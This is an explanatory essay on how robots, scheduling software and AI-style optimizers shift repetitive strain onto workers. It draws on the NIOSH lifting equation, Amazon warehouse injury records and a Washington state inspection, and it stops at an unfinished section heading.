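# Measuring the strain that AI and automation shift onto the people working beside them

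## How an optimizer can shift load onto workers

Employers install robots, conveyors, scheduling software and AI tools mainly to get more output from an hour of work. Most of these systems still need people to do things like pick items off the shelves that robots bring, check the text that models write, or clear jams. Automation therefore changes what these people do, how often they do it and how much they rest in between, for better or worse. A machine may take over the heaviest lifting in a building, or leave the remaining staff making one arm movement all day, or both. Ergonomists, who study how work fits the people doing it, have measured such effects for decades, chiefly because repeated or forceful movement can cause musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs), which are injuries to muscles, tendons, joints, nerves or the spine. AI safety researchers came separately to a related problem: a system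 that pursues a stated goal well can damage things that the goal leaves out.

### The optimizer and what its objective leaves out

In a workplace, the optimizer is the combination of software, robots and management targets that sets the work and that the firm judges by output. Singling out one part as the cause of strain rarely works. A picker, who takes ordered goods from warehouse shelves, may feel hurried because robots arrive every few seconds, because the software releases the next order as soon as the last one closes, or because a supervisor has a target to meet. If the firm drops the target, the robots' arrivals may matter much less, but if it keeps the target and slows the robots, the picker may only have less time for each item.

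*A case study evaluating the ergonomic and productivity impacts of partial automation* (Neumann, Kihlberg and colleagues, 2002) describes such a case at a Swedish plant that assembled power converters for mobile telephone stations. Operators there had worked in batches, pushing each finished cartload to the next station. One project group chose robots and a conveyor. Another, responsible for ergonomics, planned to rotate operators between tasks with different physical demands. Some components then turned out to be unsuitable for the robots and went back to the manual stations, where they were placed on a raised rack above the conveyor. The new line's manager, who had not been involved in the rotation plan, rejected it because he relied on temporary workers and did not think cross-training them was worth the cost. If an operator spent a whole shift reaching up to that rack, the robots, the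 conveyor, the staffing policy and the manager would each be partly to blame.

A side effect is a change that an optimizer causes but its objective does not count. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward has no term for the vase and so even a tiny gain on the task outweighs breaking it. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but it may not be feasible to list everything in the room that could be damaged. Strain on a worker's shoulder can be a side effect in the same way. If the objective is items per hour, a layout that adds one item and a lot of reaching scores better than a layout that adds neither.

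Economists call much of this an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the people who decide on it, so they leave it out of their decision. Smoke from a factory is the textbook case. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and they add that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. That qualification matters at work, where a picker with bad knees may be glad to stop walking long distances. The comparison with factory smoke is inexact because a worker, unlike the factory's neighbour, has a contract with the firm, and part of the cost of an injury comes back to the firm through sick leave, staff turnover and insurance. But that cost may come back years later, or fall on a different budget from the one that bought the robots.

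AI safety researchers have proposed a general remedy called the impact penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) subtracts this penalty from the reward and defines it as a weight times the deviation from a baseline, which is the state of affairs used as the reference point for measuring the side effect.

### A picker before and after the robots

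In a hypothetical warehouse, a picker spends 24 seconds walking to each item and 12 seconds handling it. Then robots start carrying the shelves to a fixed station where the picker stands. Handling still takes 12 seconds, but the next shelf is already there, so the picker handles an item every 12 seconds instead of every 36.

| | Picker walks to shelves | Robots bring shelves |
|---|---|---|
| Walking per item | 24 seconds | 0 |
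| Handling per item | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Items per hour | 100 | 300 |
| Walking per hour | 40 minutes | 0 |
| Handling per hour | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |

Output triples. No lift is heavier or quicker than before, so the load per item is unchanged. But handling per hour also triples, and the arms no longer get the 24 seconds of recovery they used to have after every item.

The revised lifting equation from NIOSH, the US government's institute for occupational safety research, gives some idea of how much that recovery helped. It multiplies a constant by factors for reach, height, travel distance, twisting, grip and frequency to get a recommended weight for a two-handed lift. *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation* (Waters, Putz-Anderson and Garg, 1994) sets the frequency factor for more than two hours of lifting at 0.75 for one lift a minute, 0.65 for two and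 0.35 for five. The walking picker makes about 1.7 lifts a minute, for a factor of 0.68 by interpolation. The picker at the robot station makes five, so the recommended weight falls by about half and the lifting index, which is the actual weight divided by the recommended one, roughly doubles. An item that scored 0.5 now scores almost 1.0, the value above which Waters and colleagues expect an increased risk of back pain for some of the workforce.

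In the equation, the lost walking appears only as a higher lifting frequency. Waters and colleagues define recovery time as light work after a period of continuous lifting. An empty-handed walk might well qualify as light work, but gaps of a few seconds between lifts do not count towards the required rest. The hand activity level is a better fit for hands and wrists. It is a rating based on how often the hand exerts itself and on its duty cycle, the share of the time it spends doing so. In the example, the duty cycle rises from one third of the hour to all of it.

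The example ignores the load that 40 minutes of walking an hour puts on the legs and feet. It also assumes that workers can keep up 12 seconds an item for a whole shift, which few people could, and that stations never run empty. Real pick rates and injury figures have to come from warehouses. The firm could also choose 200 items an hour with 20 minutes of lighter work, but an objective of items per hour doesn't favour that choice.

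### Four routes

An optimizer can shift load onto workers by making them repeat tasks faster, removing their pauses, leaving them the harder tasks, or having them supervise the machine. These changes often happen together, as the first two do in the example of the picker's hour.

A faster machine can make workers repeat the same movement more often. *Start of the Season in a Seasonal Work Context* (2024) describes a food-processing station where workers hang 25 to 27 cold chickens a minute because the conveyors move at that speed. Haste can also change how workers move. Waters and colleagues list productivity standards that cut the time per lift among the reasons people twist while lifting.

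Operators at the Swedish plant lost their pauses when the conveyor replaced the carts, since they no longer stood up to push a batch to the next station. Output over nine weeks rose by 51 percent, and labour per product fell by about a fifth. Neumann and colleagues used video to model a matched pair of assembly stations. Fetching and inserting components filled 93 percent of the modelled work on the new line, against 56 percent before. The average shoulder moment, the turning force at the joint, was 14 percent higher per minute worked, but the shoulder load per product was 30 percent lower because each unit took less time.

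The evidence is limited. Neumann and colleagues filmed one operator on the old system and five on the new. Their model also left out waiting, which took up about a fifth of the time at the new station and could have restored some of the rest the arms had lost. They cite an earlier finding that not every operator's muscles rest during such stoppages.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" for which nobody may have planned any support. Automating the easy parts of a job can make the rest harder, because an operator who steps in only when something goes wrong is out of practice and has no feel for what the process has been doing. The raised rack at the Swedish plant is a physical version of the same problem. People got the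 components that the robots could not place and had to lift their arms higher to reach them.

Supervising an automated system is more demanding than it looks. Bainbridge points to vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If the firm installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the person also cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. The load can also be physical. The robot attendants in Sweden regularly had to bend and reach into the machine to retrieve misplaced components.

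Automation also removes load. The Swedish robots placed 34 of the 60 components in each product, up from 12, and manual assembly fell by 34 percent as a share of all hours worked, which reduced the load on the workforce as a whole. But the remaining assembly was concentrated at six manual stations instead of 16, and in the wider study of the plant, 59 percent of operators reported neck or shoulder trouble related to the kind Neumann and colleagues had modelled.

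### Load, strain and pacing

Load is what the work demands of a person, and strain is the effect on that person's body or mind. Five lifts a minute is a load, the same for everyone at the station. An aching shoulder at the end of the week is strain, which varies with age, training, sleep and other use of the shoulder. The international standard ISO 10075 makes the same distinction for mental work. KAN's *Mental workload*, an account of the standard from the German commission for occupational safety and standardization, explains that "stress" there means all outside influences on a person and "strain" means their impact on the individual.

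Strain can help as well as harm. KAN lists both growing competence and burnout as possible long-term results, so a firm that cut mental workload to zero would not be helping its staff. Bainbridge's operator, who has nothing to do until an emergency, is close to that case. Measures of physical load include weight, posture and repetition. Mental workload, the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up, usually requires questionnaires, observation or physiological signals. A single change can lower one kind of load and raise the other, as when a picker stops lifting and starts watching robots.

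Pacing is control of a worker's speed by a machine, a software queue or an enforced rate. The older engineering definition, in IISE's terminology standard *Z94.17*, covers only machine or mechanical control. The choice of definition affects who is counted as paced. *Risk factors for shoulder disorders among French workers* counted people as exposed if they answered yes to either of two questions: whether a machine's automatic rate imposed their pace, and whether a product's automatic movement did. A picker who works to a software queue and an hourly target could truthfully answer no to both.

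It is not very clear how much harm pacing does by itself. *Machine Pacing and Shiftwork* (1987), a review, found the evidence suggestive of effects on health and performance, whose size probably depends on the situation and the person. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Work Pacing* (2011), drawing on a much older analysis of 85 studies, recommends that people set their own pace in tasks with a high cognitive or perceptual load. Both predate modern software queues. Pacing is best understood as a kind of load, so showing that a system paces people is not enough to show that it strains them.

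### What makes a measure valid

An ergonomic metric turns posture, force, repetition or duration into a score that estimates the risk of a musculoskeletal disorder (MSD). Calling such a metric validated means claiming that repeated ratings agree, that the score measures what it is meant to measure, and that it predicts later harm.

Much ergonomic scoring depends on someone who watches a job and fills in a worksheet, and experienced ergonomists who watch the same film often arrive at different risk levels. Cameras may reduce this disagreement. *A Systematic Review of the Accuracy, Validity, and Reliability of Markerless Versus Marker Camera-Based 3D Motion Capture* reports joint-angle errors below three degrees for the best systems that track markers on the body, and finds that many systems without markers now approach acceptable accuracy. But consistent measurements can still be wrong, because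 a camera may return the same wrong angle every time, and even an accurate angle provides little information about force.

A measure's ability to predict injuries takes longest to establish, because researchers have to score jobs first and then wait for injuries. The lifting index has done comparatively well. According to the foreword to the 2021 edition of the NIOSH manual, later studies validated it as a measure of risk. But Waters and colleagues warned that nobody knew the shape of the relation between the index and back pain, so one could rank two jobs without being able to say how many more people would get hurt in the worse one. A ranking may be enough for an inspector, but a penalty inside an objective needs an exchange rate between load and output, which a ranking does not supply. KAN makes a similar point about mental strain, noting that the standard calls for the most precise methods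 when the results will guide the design of work and accepts rougher ones for a first overview.

### Early and late indicators, and two uses

Injury counts measure harm directly, but only after it has happened, and they miss some of it. Moore, Wurzelbacher and colleagues (2022), in *What Measures Can Companies Use to Evaluate Safety Management Practices*, note that a low injury rate can reflect underreporting or chance, and that companies with few injuries may have too few to reveal a trend. The delay can be so long that a warehouse would have replaced its software many times before the harm was counted. Stjernbrandt, Liv and colleagues (2025), in *Occupational biomechanical risk factors for carpal tunnel syndrome surgery*, studied 203,866 Swedish construction workers who had joined a health surveillance programme between 1971 and 1993, and counted their operations from 2001 to 2019.

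Early indicators measure exposure, such as lifts per minute or minutes of handling per hour, or the practices meant to control it. They are available at once, but they deserve trust only if they are associated with later harm. *Association between work-related biomechanical risk factors and the occurrence of carpal tunnel syndrome* pools four high-quality studies that test for such an association with hand activity level combined with peak force. Moore and colleagues ran a similar test on a safety questionnaire that Ohio employers filled in for the state's workers' compensation insurer. Of the 32 hazards listed in the questionnaire, 12 were associated with higher claim rates or costs, as predicted. Better ratings for safety training were associated with more claims, possibly because claims had prompted the training or because training encouraged people to report early. On every rating item,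 more than 15 percent of respondents gave themselves the top mark, and the researchers suspect that some did so because the insurer could see their answers.

A firm can build a measure of load into the optimizer, either as an impact penalty or as a hard limit that the optimizer may not exceed, however much output it would gain. With a limit of 40 handling minutes an hour, the picker's station would run at 200 items an hour instead of 300. The measure must be an early indicator, because the software has to have the figure before it assigns the next task.

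The other use is an outside audit, where an inspector, insurer or researcher compares the work with a baseline. Auditors can take months, interview people, read injury records and decide what to measure after they have seen the job. Whoever writes the limit has to decide what to measure beforehand, and the optimizer can still change anything the limit leaves out. A cap on handling minutes does not restrict weight, reach or twisting, so the 200 items could be the heaviest in the building.

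## Robotic warehouses and injury records

US employers must log work injuries and report yearly totals to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Amazon runs some of its fulfilment centres, the warehouses that pack online orders, with robots and others without, so its injury logs allow a large-scale comparison of the two. Academic researchers, journalists, a coalition of unions and Amazon itself have made that comparison. Their findings range from a 40 percent fall in severe injuries to a rise of more than 50 percent in serious ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how each classified the injuries.

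### From walking the aisles to standing at a station

Goods-to-person robots are low, wheeled machines that bring shelves to the picker. Kowalski (2025) explains in *Unfulfilled* that the robots set the route and pace and do the hauling, while the worker takes items out or puts new stock in. Pickers no longer need to know where items are stored. At the retailer Kowalski studied, they could start after about an hour of instruction instead of several weeks.

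In Amazon warehouses without robots, workers often walk 10 to 20 miles a day, according to Anway, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law site OnLabor. Reveal's investigation *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), which drew on the company's internal safety reports, reports that pickers who walked handled about 100 items an hour. Amazon expected pickers with robots to reach up to 400, or one item every nine seconds, so the hypothetical picker's increase from 100 items an hour to 300 was realistic. Stowers, who fill the shelves, work at a similar speed. Anway describes one who had to place an item every 11 seconds, sometimes from a stepladder, and who damaged her back after lifting nearly 100,000 items in two months.

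Managers set these rates, which the robots made possible. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon's warehouse workers, describes metrics that specify a pace and handheld devices that record whether each worker keeps to it. Workers told Reveal that managers wrote up people who missed their targets and could fire those who fell too far behind.

Kowalski's survey gives some idea of how robots affect workers when output targets are the same. It covered 1,506 hourly workers at 16 warehouses of one US retailer in 2022 and 2023. The warehouses handled the same goods under the same procedures, but some used robots, some conveyors and some hand-pulled carts. Output standards and actual productivity did not differ significantly between them. Workers in the robotic warehouses reported about the same physical demands as those in the cart warehouses, even though a full cart weighs hundreds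 of pounds. They also reported less say over their work, less support from supervisors and colleagues, and more alienation. Among people who worked directly with robots, those at goods-to-person stations reported higher physical demands than those who walked with a mobile robot.

The survey is correlational, and with only 16 sites it could have missed a modest difference in physical load. Still, it suggests that the higher targets account for much of the extra load at Amazon, and that standing in one spot also adds some.

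### How the rates are built

An injury is recordable under OSHA's rules if it requires medical treatment beyond first aid, time off work or a change to the worker's job. The recordable rate is

recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked,

where 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The DART rate uses the same formula but counts only cases that led to days away, restricted duty or job transfer. It therefore has two components: lost-time cases, in which the worker missed work, and light-duty cases, in which the worker stayed but could not do the normal job.

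*Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US labour unions, gives injury figures for Amazon's American warehouse and delivery sites. In 2024 these sites reported 39,062 recordable cases for a workforce equivalent to 649,293 full-time employees, a rate of 6.0 per 100. Of those cases, 7,624 were lost-time and 29,070 were light-duty, which gives a DART rate of 5.7 per 100.

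Injury rates at small sites are volatile, because a single injury at a warehouse where employees work 200,000 hours a year moves the rate by a full point. *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* (Al Elew and Oh, 2020), the data notes to Reveal's investigation, therefore leaves out sites with fewer hours than that. It also defines "serious" injuries as those that require time off or job restrictions, which makes Reveal's serious injury rate a DART rate. The Strategic Organizing Center uses "serious" the same way.

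### Fewer severe injuries and more non-severe ones

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, which Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran circulated as a working paper in 2023 and published in 2025, separates severe from non-severe injuries differently. It compares robotic with traditional fulfilment centres, using data on more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. George Mason University, Greenwood's employer, gives the study's definitions in *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, cause people to miss work. Non-severe injuries are sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that often lead to reassignment or light duty but not to missed work.

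By that account, robotic centres had 40 percent fewer severe injuries than traditional ones, which the researchers attribute to robots taking over heavy lifting and long walks. The robotic centres also had 77 percent more non-severe injuries, with the sharpest increase around the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale, when demand was highest.

The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers for possible explanations of the injury figures. People who worked alongside robots described the job as "not physically exhausting" and preferred it to work at the older sites. But they also reported pick rates two to three times as high in some cases, and work so repetitive that it burned some of them out and led others to "zone out". People who post about their jobs are not a random sample of the workforce, but their accounts fit the injury figures and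 suggest that workers can find a job easier even when it is harder on their wrists.

Subtracting 40 from 77 does not give the overall percentage change in injuries, because the two percentages apply to different starting numbers. The table applies the same percentage changes to invented injury counts per 1,000 workers at two firms.

| | Traditional site | Robotic site | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
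| Firm A, severe | 50 | 30 | −40% |
| Firm A, non-severe | 10 | 18 | +77% |
| Firm A, total | 60 | 48 | −20% |
| Firm B, severe | 20 | 12 | −40% |
| Firm B, non-severe | 40 | 71 | +77% |
| Firm B, total | 60 | 83 | +38% |

If a traditional site has S severe and N non-severe injuries, robots change the total by 0.77N − 0.40S. The total rises when there are more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones. The Strategic Organizing Center counted about 125 light-duty cases per 100 lost-time cases across Amazon in 2020. At that ratio, total injuries would be 25 percent higher at a robotic site. But the ratio includes robotic sites, where light-duty cases should be more common. If half the workforce had been at such sites, the ratio at traditional ones would have been nearer 72 to 100, and the difference in total injuries only about 9 percent. The total therefore probably rose,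 but the two published percentages are not enough to calculate by how much.

Counting cases also gives a broken leg the same weight as a strained wrist. Weighting them by severity would seem to favour robotic warehouses, though a "non-severe" injury can still keep someone from their normal work for a long time. Amazon's sites reported 210,227 days away from work in 2024, or about 28 per lost-time case, and 1.69 million days of restricted duty. Dividing the restricted days by the number of light-duty cases gives 58 days each, but the true average is lower because some of those days belonged to workers who had returned from time off.

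### More serious injuries at robotic sites

Reveal obtained weekly injury data for more than 150 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2019. Among warehouses of the most common type, which ship small and medium-sized items, those with robots had a serious injury rate more than 50 percent higher over those years than those without. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Primed for Pain* also found higher injury rates at automated sites. Anway quotes the center's figure for 2019 of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic facilities, over 54 percent more than at the others. The agreement between the two analyses is weaker evidence than it seems, because they largely counted the same injuries in the same years.

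Different definitions could explain only part of the apparent contradiction between these results and a 40 percent fall in severe injuries. Reveal's "serious" category includes the light-duty cases that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe, so a large enough rise in those cases would push up the combined rate even as lost-time cases fell. But for a 40 percent fall in severe injuries and a 77 percent rise in non-severe ones to produce a combined rise of 50 percent, traditional sites would have needed more than three light-duty cases for every lost-time case, far above the ratio for Amazon as a whole in 2020.

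The choice of years may explain part of the remaining gap. Burtch and colleagues included 2020, when Amazon eased production pressure to make room for COVID precautions and injuries dropped. Amazon commissioned internal studies to explain the drop. The choice of buildings may matter too, since Reveal's comparison covered one type of warehouse.

A change in how Amazon handled injured workers makes both sets of figures harder to interpret. Reveal found in the internal reports that Amazon's safety team introduced a "temporary light duty" scheme in 2019. Instead of time off, people too badly hurt for warehouse work got other tasks, such as tagging photos to train machine learning software, or were loaned to nonprofit organisations. The safety director for Amazon's robotic warehouses wrote that the scheme could cut lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70 percent. Lost-time injuries fell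 that year, but light-duty injuries rose by just as much.

If robotic warehouses adopted the scheme sooner than traditional ones, part of the 40 percent fall and part of the 77 percent rise came from relabelling lost-time cases as light duty. Relabelling is unlikely to explain most of either change, because the scheme began more than halfway through the five years studied. It also can't explain Reveal's result, because moving a case from lost time to light duty doesn't change the DART rate.

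Amazon disputes that its robots make work more dangerous. When Reveal published its findings, the company objected to the "serious injury" category and said that the recuperation time it grants inflated the numbers, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). The article also noted that the findings were correlational. Amazon later said that its recordable and lost-time injury rates in 2022 were lower at robotic sites than at others, but it gave no figures.

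The lower lost-time rate is consistent with Burtch and colleagues' findings. The lower recordable rate is harder to reconcile with Reveal's finding, because recordable injuries include light-duty cases. The work may have improved between 2019 and 2022. Amazon says it introduced AI models that place stock so workers handle more of it between mid-thigh and mid-chest, with less reaching and bending.

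The mix of sites could also produce the conflict. Suppose robotic warehouses handle only small goods and have 7 injuries per 100 workers, while traditional warehouses have 5 when they handle small goods and 11 when they handle bulky ones, with equal numbers of workers in each group. The traditional sites then average 8, so the robotic sites look safer even though they have a higher injury rate than traditional sites handling the same goods. Amazon did not list the sites in its comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

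### Peak weeks

The strongest hint that pace matters is that injury rates vary within the year, while the buildings and robots stay the same from one week to the next. The weeks of Prime Day and Cyber Monday had the highest serious injury rates of 2019, according to Reveal, although Amazon had publicly denied that rates rose in those periods. Serious injuries also rose during Prime Day in 2024, when the Strategic Organizing Center counted 770 in the week before the sale and 1,032 in the week of the sale.

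These are counts, not rates, so some of the increase must reflect longer hours and additional staff. New seasonal workers may also get hurt more easily, whatever the pace of work. An internal Amazon report from June 2019 predicted more injuries during Prime week for both reasons, and labelled mandatory overtime and the influx of new workers "high-risk situations".

Amazon was testing two measures at the time to limit the physical load on workers directly. One rotated workers between jobs, and the safety team found that it reduced injuries. The other blocked off the highest and lowest shelves so that workers didn't have to stretch or stoop. Both targeted ergonomic problems such as repetition and bending, to which the safety team attributed 74 percent of the 2018 injuries among pickers and stowers at robotic warehouses. But half the rotation sites stopped rotating workers for Prime week, and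 five of the six sites testing the blocked shelves suspended that test in the run-up. Managers could set both measures aside when there were enough orders, whereas a hard limit would have stayed in force during the weeks when workers needed it most.

### Recent figures and newer robots

The Strategic Organizing Center's data show how the mix of injuries at Amazon changed after 2020. The table gives cases per 100 full-time workers at Amazon's American warehouse and delivery sites, whether or not they use robots.

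| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Light-duty | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| DART rate (both) | 5.9 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

Lost-time injuries fell by more than half in four years while light-duty injuries rose by about a third, and the DART rate ended 5 percent lower. Either more robots or wider use of temporary light duty could have caused this shift, and it is impossible to distinguish between them from the totals alone. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on which rate is used. The Nation (2024) reported that Amazon highlighted its lost-time improvement in a safety report that did not address light duty, where the company's rate was 5.1 per 100 workers, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry. Amazon's representative called the reporting categories "subjective" and said that competitors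 file their injuries under different codes.

For 2025, Amazon reports a global recordable injury rate 43 percent lower than six years earlier and a lost-time injury rate 70 percent lower. In its American warehouses, it reports decreases of 39 and 79 percent. The company says its rate of musculoskeletal disorders also fell by 43 percent, though these still account for more than half of its recordable injuries. It again gives no separate figure for light duty, and it does not distinguish robotic sites from others.

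The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found a much smaller improvement, with the recordable rate down 10 percent from 2020 to 2024. The figures differ partly because Amazon starts from 2019, a year with a high rate, while the center starts from 2020, when the pandemic had slowed the work. Amazon's figures also include 2025, when the recordable rate at its American warehouses fell 16 percent.

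The robots have changed as well. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reported that Amazon had more than a million by October 2026. Most still carry shelves to people, but Amazon planned to more than double its number of robotic arms during 2026, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). One of these arms, Vulcan, has a sense of touch and handles items on the top shelves and near the floor. Amazon began using it at warehouses in Spokane and Hamburg in 2025 and expects to use it more widely in 2027.

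If Vulcan takes over the awkward reaches, pickers will spend less time in postures that strain their shoulders and backs, but they may also get a steadier run of easy picks with no reason to slow down. Plans for such machines can change quickly. In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robotic arms, and promised less repetitive work (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*). By late February 2026, it had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations.

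Amazon calls the older findings about robots and injuries flawed and outdated. The robotic-site comparisons by Reveal, the Strategic Organizing Center, and Burtch and colleagues do all stop at 2020. Amazon's own comparison covers only one year.

### What the injury log misses

An injury enters the log only if someone reports it and a clinician or manager then does something that makes it recordable, and either step can fail. In 2015 OSHA found that an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey had left more than two dozen injuries off its log. Reveal later reported that a warehouse in Colorado had switched medical clinics as part of an effort to lower its recordable rate. Three medical providers at the new clinic said their directors had told them to avoid treatments that would make Amazon workers' injuries recordable. The clinic's owner denied personally pressuring staff.

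Amazon replies that since 2016 it has recorded all injuries, however minor, and that other companies report too few. If that is right, comparisons with the rest of the industry make Amazon look worse than it is. Comparisons between its own robotic and traditional sites are more reliable, if the sites all record injuries the same way.

Comparisons with industry averages can also mislead. In its 2021 reports, Amazon moved 393 sites from the warehouse category to the courier category, though the Strategic Organizing Center could see no change in the work. Amazon has also compared itself with the average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees. In 2024 it employed 79 percent of the people in that group, so the average largely reflected Amazon's own warehouses.

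Fatigue and pain can go unrecorded in injury logs. In a University of Illinois Chicago survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, 69 percent had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion from the job (Fortune, 2023). About a third had done so three or more times. The survey was online, and people in pain may have been more likely to answer it. But a worker who stays home for two days without reporting an injury adds nothing to the recordable rate, and the rest may even prevent an injury that would have been recorded.

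Injury data arrive late and are too sparse to guide the software that assigns tasks. A warehouse with 1,000 full-time workers and a DART rate of 6 has about 60 such injuries a year, little more than one a week, so a bad week could easily be chance. Using either the lost-time rate or the DART rate as a penalty in an optimizer would also reward relabelling injuries, though in different ways. A firm can lower its lost-time rate by sending an injured stower to tag photos. The DART rate still counts that injury and is the better choice for an outside auditor, but a clinic can lower it by giving first aid instead of prescriptions and work restrictions.

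Inspectors can identify hazards by observing the work, before injuries occur. In December 2015, about a year after Amazon presented its first robotic warehouses, OSHA warned the company about repeated bending, repeated exertion and ten-hour shifts spent standing at a robotic site in New Jersey. It recommended an extra rest break and job rotation, but by 2020 Amazon had not adopted either across its network. OSHA's methods also have weaknesses, and GAO, the US government's audit office, has called on the agency to improve how it identifies ergonomic hazards in warehouses and then check whether workers are better protected.

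## An ergonomic inspection of Amazon's warehouse in Kent, Washington

In August 2021, a worker at Amazon's warehouse in Kent, south of Seattle, complained to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, which enforces the state's workplace safety law. The department sent ergonomists to measure how people there lifted, reached and gripped. *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2022) reports that the ergonomists found a serious hazard in 10 of the 12 jobs they evaluated. The state fined Amazon $60,000. Amazon appealed, and a judge dismissed the case in July 2024.

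These measurements avoid the delay and underreporting that weaken injury logs. But an auditor who relies on them has to show that a bad score means people are likely to get hurt, and the judge in the Washington case was not persuaded that it did.

### Choosing the jobs

The inspectors first walked through the building on September 14, 2021. In *Declaration of Richard Goggins*, Goggins (2022), the department's lead ergonomist, recalls using the site's injury data and his observations at other Amazon warehouses to help identify jobs with known risk factors. The items at Kent were smaller and lighter than those at DuPont, a warehouse he had inspected earlier, but people worked faster. He marked many jobs for closer study because workers moved quickly, grasped items frequently and kept moving in and out of awkward positions.

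The state then hired two occupational physicians and a professor of ergonomics to help measure these jobs in December 2021 and January 2022. According to *Declaration* (Harrison, Rempel and Harris Adamson, 2022), the team collected video, surveyed workers, and recorded body postures, workstation dimensions, box weights and the forces people applied. Bloomberg reported that the team observed more than 50 employees over three days, in an article reprinted on the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon on Trial* page. Amazon at first refused to allow electronic monitors, and the state had to get a court order.

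The inspectors went looking for bad jobs, so 10 out of 12 is not an estimate of the share of jobs in the building that are hazardous. Harrison and colleagues were also the state's expert witnesses, and they wrote their declaration to oppose Amazon's request to delay any changes until its appeal was over. Amazon's ergonomists and lawyers accompanied the inspectors, which made gross measurement errors less likely but may also have affected how people worked.

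Amazon's written ergonomics programme recommended ten assessment tools, including the lifting equation and the hand activity limit. Harrison and colleagues thought the programme was well designed but found no sign that managers at Kent had followed it. When Goggins asked for the site's past assessments, Amazon called the request overbroad and supplied only one, for picking. Amazon's staff had rated that job high risk for the shoulder, elbow, hand and wrist, then followed up with a posture score, which Goggins considered a poor fit for repetitive reaching and grasping.

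### The lifting equation

Washington has no rule that limits how often or how much a person may lift at work. The team therefore used the tools that American ergonomists ordinarily use, chiefly the revised NIOSH lifting equation. In the manual by Waters and colleagues, the recommended weight limit for a two-handed lift is

RWL = LC × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM.

The load constant LC is 23 kg (51 pounds), the maximum recommended weight under ideal conditions. Each of the six multipliers is 1 under ideal conditions and smaller otherwise. The last column gives their values for a 5 kg box that a worker holds 40 cm out and lifts 50 cm from a height of 75 cm, with a 30 degree twist and a good grip.

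| Multiplier | What it depends on | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM, horizontal | Distance H of the hands in front of the ankles, in cm | 25 ÷ H | 0.625 |
| VM, vertical | Height V of the hands at the start, in cm | 1 − 0.003 × \|V − 75\| | 1.00 |
| DM, distance | Vertical travel D, in cm | 0.82 + 4.5 ÷ D | 0.91 |
| AM, asymmetry | Twist A away from straight ahead, in degrees | 1 − 0.0032 × A | 0.904 |
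| FM, frequency | Lifts per minute, hours of lifting and starting height | Look-up table | Varies |
| CM, coupling | Quality of the grip | Look-up table, from 1.00 down to 0.90 | 1.00 |

Multiplying everything except the frequency factor gives 11.8 kg. Reach lowers the limit the most, since holding the box 40 cm out instead of 25 cm cuts it by more than a third. The next table shows how the remaining factor, pace, affects the lifting index when the lifting goes on for eight hours.

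| Lifts per minute | FM | Recommended weight | Lifting index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 8.9 kg | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 5.3 kg | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 2.1 kg | 2.35 |

The box, the reach and the twist are the same in every row, yet the index rises from well below 1 to well above 2. It also rises faster than the pace of lifting. Doubling the pace from four lifts a minute to eight multiplies the index by two and a half.

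At higher rates the frequency factor falls to zero. Over a full day this happens at nine lifts a minute if the hands start below 75 cm, and above 15 lifts a minute it happens regardless of the job's duration or the hands' height. The recommended weight is then zero, so calculating the index would require dividing by zero. An inspector can still call such a job unsafe, but a planning program that used the index as a penalty would have no value for comparing a job at 16 lifts a minute with one at 25. A hard limit on the lift rate would avoid this problem.

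The equation's table also stops at eight hours, while Amazon's shifts at Kent lasted ten. The inspectors therefore thought their calculations probably understated the risk, according to The Chronicle's *Hazardous by design*. The calculations could also overstate it. When people lift in bursts, the manual's method averages the rate over 15 minutes, so someone who makes ten lifts a minute for eight minutes and then does light work for seven counts as making 5.3 lifts a minute. Harrison and colleagues report average rates but not how long people kept them up.

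### Does a high index predict back pain?

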